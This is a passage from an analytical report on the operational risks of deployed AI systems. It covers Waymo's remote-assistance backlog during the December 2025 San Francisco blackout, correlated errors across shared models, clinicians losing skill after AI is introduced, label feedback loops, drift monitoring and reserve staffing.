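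This risk barely shows in long-run averages. If such conditions affect one hour in 200, the average share of cases handed over rises only from 2% to 2.07%. Staff could shorten the queue by lowering the confidence threshold, but the model would then decide cases with lower confidence scores, in conditions where those scores may already be too high.

### The San Francisco power failure

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In uncertain situations, a car can send a question to a remote assistant. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of some Waymo cars stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

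According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of a large power failure. The cars sometimes request a person's confirmation first, and so many requests came at once that day that a backlog formed. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power failures.

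Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest.

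It is unclear how many of the stops the requests for confirmation caused. Waymo says some had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and gives no separate count for dark lights. At least one problem came well before the surge. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The backlog is a good explanation for much of the evening's disruption, but probably not all of it.

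City records contain 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold, so the hotline had a backlog too. SFMTA says its staff put their regular duties ahead of reporting incidents, so the true number is probably higher.

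The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars across several cities, or about 36 cars per assistant, though it is unclear how many assistants were on duty. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, suggests that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order. Smith presents this as speculation.

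Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This means fewer human checks just when conditions are unusual. That is a sensible tradeoff if the assistants nearly always told the cars to go ahead, but Waymo does not say in its account how often they did. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The company declined to say when it would be able to respond faster.

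### Organisations that share a model

A hospital whose model fails might borrow radiologists from its neighbours. That won't work if the neighbours use the same model and it is failing there too. Researchers call this shared dependence on a single system algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose ten hospitals each have a 10% chance that a software update to their scanners will badly disrupt their model. On average, one hospital will be affected, whether or not they share a model. If they use different models that fail independently, the chance that five or more are affected at once is about 0.2%. If they all use the same model and receive the same update, there is a 10% chance that all ten are affected.

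Buying models from different companies may not make their failures independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one dataset, they did so 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

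*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the answers were yes, two forecasters who independently picked random probabilities between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

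The overall harm of a shared model is also debatable. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing a model makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. They do find that a variety of models provides more information if the shared model would be no better than each of the others. A hospital group choosing between one excellent model and several mediocre ones might therefore reasonably prefer the excellent one and arrange emergency backup some other way.

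Using different models does not always reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many equally accurate models can give different answers about the same person, much as the retrained copies of ResNet-50 differed on pixelated images. Before relying on a neighbouring hospital that uses a different model, a hospital should run both models on the same difficult films and count how often both fail on the same film.

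### Losing practice

People who work with a model every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

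*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the association remained after adjustment for other factors.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the detection rate may have been falling already. Even if introducing AI caused the decline, the reason may have been a change in how the centres organised their work rather than a loss of skill. The study also cannot show whether the decline lasted beyond three months. Its results are a reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but they don't establish that AI makes doctors lose their skills.

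The benefits of AI could also outweigh such a loss. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, which the same review describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If both effects occurred at one clinic, its patients as a group would still benefit as long as doctors used AI in more than about 29% of colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because the two studies started from very different detection rates. But the loss of skill would harm patients when the AI was unavailable or had failed.

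### People and models that learn from each other

People may also adopt a model's bias. Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants and found that interacting with a biased AI system made people's judgements more biased. The effect was larger than when people interacted with each other, and participants were often unaware of how much the system had influenced them. The experiments covered perceptual, emotional and social judgements, so the effect on trained specialists could differ.

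Doctors' diagnoses can also influence the model if a hospital uses them to retrain it. If a hospital used the pathologists' final diagnoses from the lung trial as labels, more than three quarters of the labels for cases the model got wrong would repeat its error. When a model cannot tell certain cases apart, training favours the most common label among them, so the new version would probably make the same mistake. It would also get an excellent score on a test set with labels from the same source.

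Patients' outcomes can be misleading too. If a correct sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert may be recorded as a false alarm. A model retrained on those records could learn to stop raising alerts for patients like those its alerts had helped.

To keep a model's answers from influencing the labels used to test and retrain it, a hospital can have doctors diagnose a random sample of cases without seeing those answers. Laboratory results can also serve as labels if the model did not influence who was tested. Neither method fully solves the problem that treatment prompted by an alert may prevent the outcome the model predicted, because doctors cannot leave patients untreated to find out whether the alert was right.

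### Monitoring a system in use

Hospitals often learn the right diagnosis late or never, so monitoring usually relies on indirect signs. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried three of these signs with two commercial X-ray products at two British hospital trusts, using old X-rays to simulate daily use. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

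The first check looked for unusual images and flagged 78 of 898. About 90% of those had a problem with image quality, such as poor positioning, so the check is useful for quality control. But the number flagged is not evidence of a shift, because the researchers set the cutoff using the same images, in a way that would always flag somewhat under a tenth of them.

The second check tracked how often each product reported each finding. Let $p$ be the expected probability of a positive result, given the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the standard method keeps a running total and adds

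$$\log\frac{2}{1+p}\ \text{ after a positive result},\qquad -\log(1+p)\ \text{ after a negative one}$$

With $p=0.1$, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If one result in ten is positive, as expected, the total tends to fall. If the odds of a positive result have doubled, the total tends to rise until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm. The method gave four alarms, including those for unusually few positive results. Some may have been due to chance, because each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. With 40 charts, two false alarms would be typical.

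The third check measured how often readers accepted the product's output. This did not change at one hospital trust. At the other, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to just over 80% over ten sessions in three months. Luis and colleagues point out that the rise could reflect either over-reliance or justified confidence, because they had no correct diagnoses to compare with. With only four readers at each trust, the difference between the trusts may have little to do with the hospitals.

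Disagreement can even fall while the combined system gets worse. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, with $e$, $c$ and $u$ as before, a person's final answer differs from the model's in a share

$$ec+(1-e)u$$

of cases. In the following invented example, the model's error rate doubles as the radiologists come to trust it more.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate ($e$) | 5% | 10% |
| Share of its errors that people correct ($c$) | 60% | 20% |
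| Share of its right answers that people overturn ($u$) | 5% | 2% |
| Disagreement with the model | 7.75% | 3.8% |
| Combined error rate | 6.75% | 9.8% |

A manager who saw only the fourth row might conclude that the model had improved.

All three checks look for change, so they can miss a model that was poor from the start. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these rates themselves. Indirect checks can also miss concept shift. For both reasons, a hospital still needs a regular sample of cases with independently checked diagnoses.

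Monitoring data can disappear as well. At one of the two trusts, the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it, so they could analyse images and outputs at only one trust. A hospital investigating a harmful mistake could lose its evidence in the same way.

### Reserve staff and a safe state

A sudden surge is easier to detect than a slow decline. In the first example, about three cases need review every ten minutes before the shift, and 25 after it. An alarm set at ten cases would go off by mistake about once every three days, but would nearly always detect the shift within ten minutes, when about 20 cases were waiting. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. In the example, 110 cases would be waiting by then.

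Keeping enough staff for 150 reviews an hour would be expensive, since they would be busy only 13% of the time on ordinary days. On-call staff would cost less. If they arrived after an hour and raised capacity to 200 reviews an hour, they would then clear the backlog of 120 in about two and a half hours. In Insurance Journal (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cummings and the engineer Philip Koopman also want additional permit requirements for robotaxi companies once their fleets exceed a certain size.

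The event that causes a surge must not also impair the reserve. The San Francisco power failure also hit Waymo's facilities, and emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, so neither could easily cover a shortage at the other. No experiments have compared reserves of different sizes, so the case for reserve staff is based on arithmetic and incidents like this one.

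Some requests may go unanswered however large the reserve is, so designers need to decide what happens to them. Smith argues that a car that stops in an active traffic lane to wait for help has not reached a safe state, and that it should keep moving safely or get out of the way. During the suspension, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. However, a car that is already stuck behind another may not be able to pull over.

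For a hospital, a safe state could mean marking the film clearly as unread and returning it to the ordinary queue, which is sorted by patients' symptoms. The system should never report "no pneumonia" just because nobody has answered. Returning a film to the queue is safe only if the patient can wait, so the hospital also needs a way for doctors to treat urgent cases without the model or a reviewer.

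### Practice without the model and rules for switching it off

Regular work without the model might help people keep their skills. The colonoscopy study gives a reason to try this, but it does not show whether practice would prevent a decline or how much would be enough. Practice sessions would at least make it possible to measure unaided performance and collect labels that the model had not influenced. A clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period it compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, so it would have to pool results from many doctors.

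A hospital should also decide in advance which signs justify switching the model off, who may do it, and how. At a hearing about the power failure, Waymo said it had not paused its service immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. That protocol is reasonable for one passenger, but it kept cars on the road as the queue grew.

The controls that let people take over from a machine also need testing. Driverless cars added to gridlock in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying that manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed".

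In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Software that tells cars about a blackout does little to help in a flood. Less than a week later, the company agreed to pause service before a forecast storm arrived (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026). Stopping in advance avoids stranded cars and the surge in requests, but it works only for conditions that someone can predict.

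Switching an AI system off also causes problems. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless cars off the streets during major events could be only a short-term solution, because people such as cleaners and emergency room staff still have to travel. When a hospital switches off AI that helps read scans, the work goes back to the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% and increased the number of cancers found. A screening programme that cut its staff to match would face about 80% more reading when it switched the AI off. Before making such cuts, it should work out how many mammograms its remaining radiologists could read unaided and which patients could safely wait.
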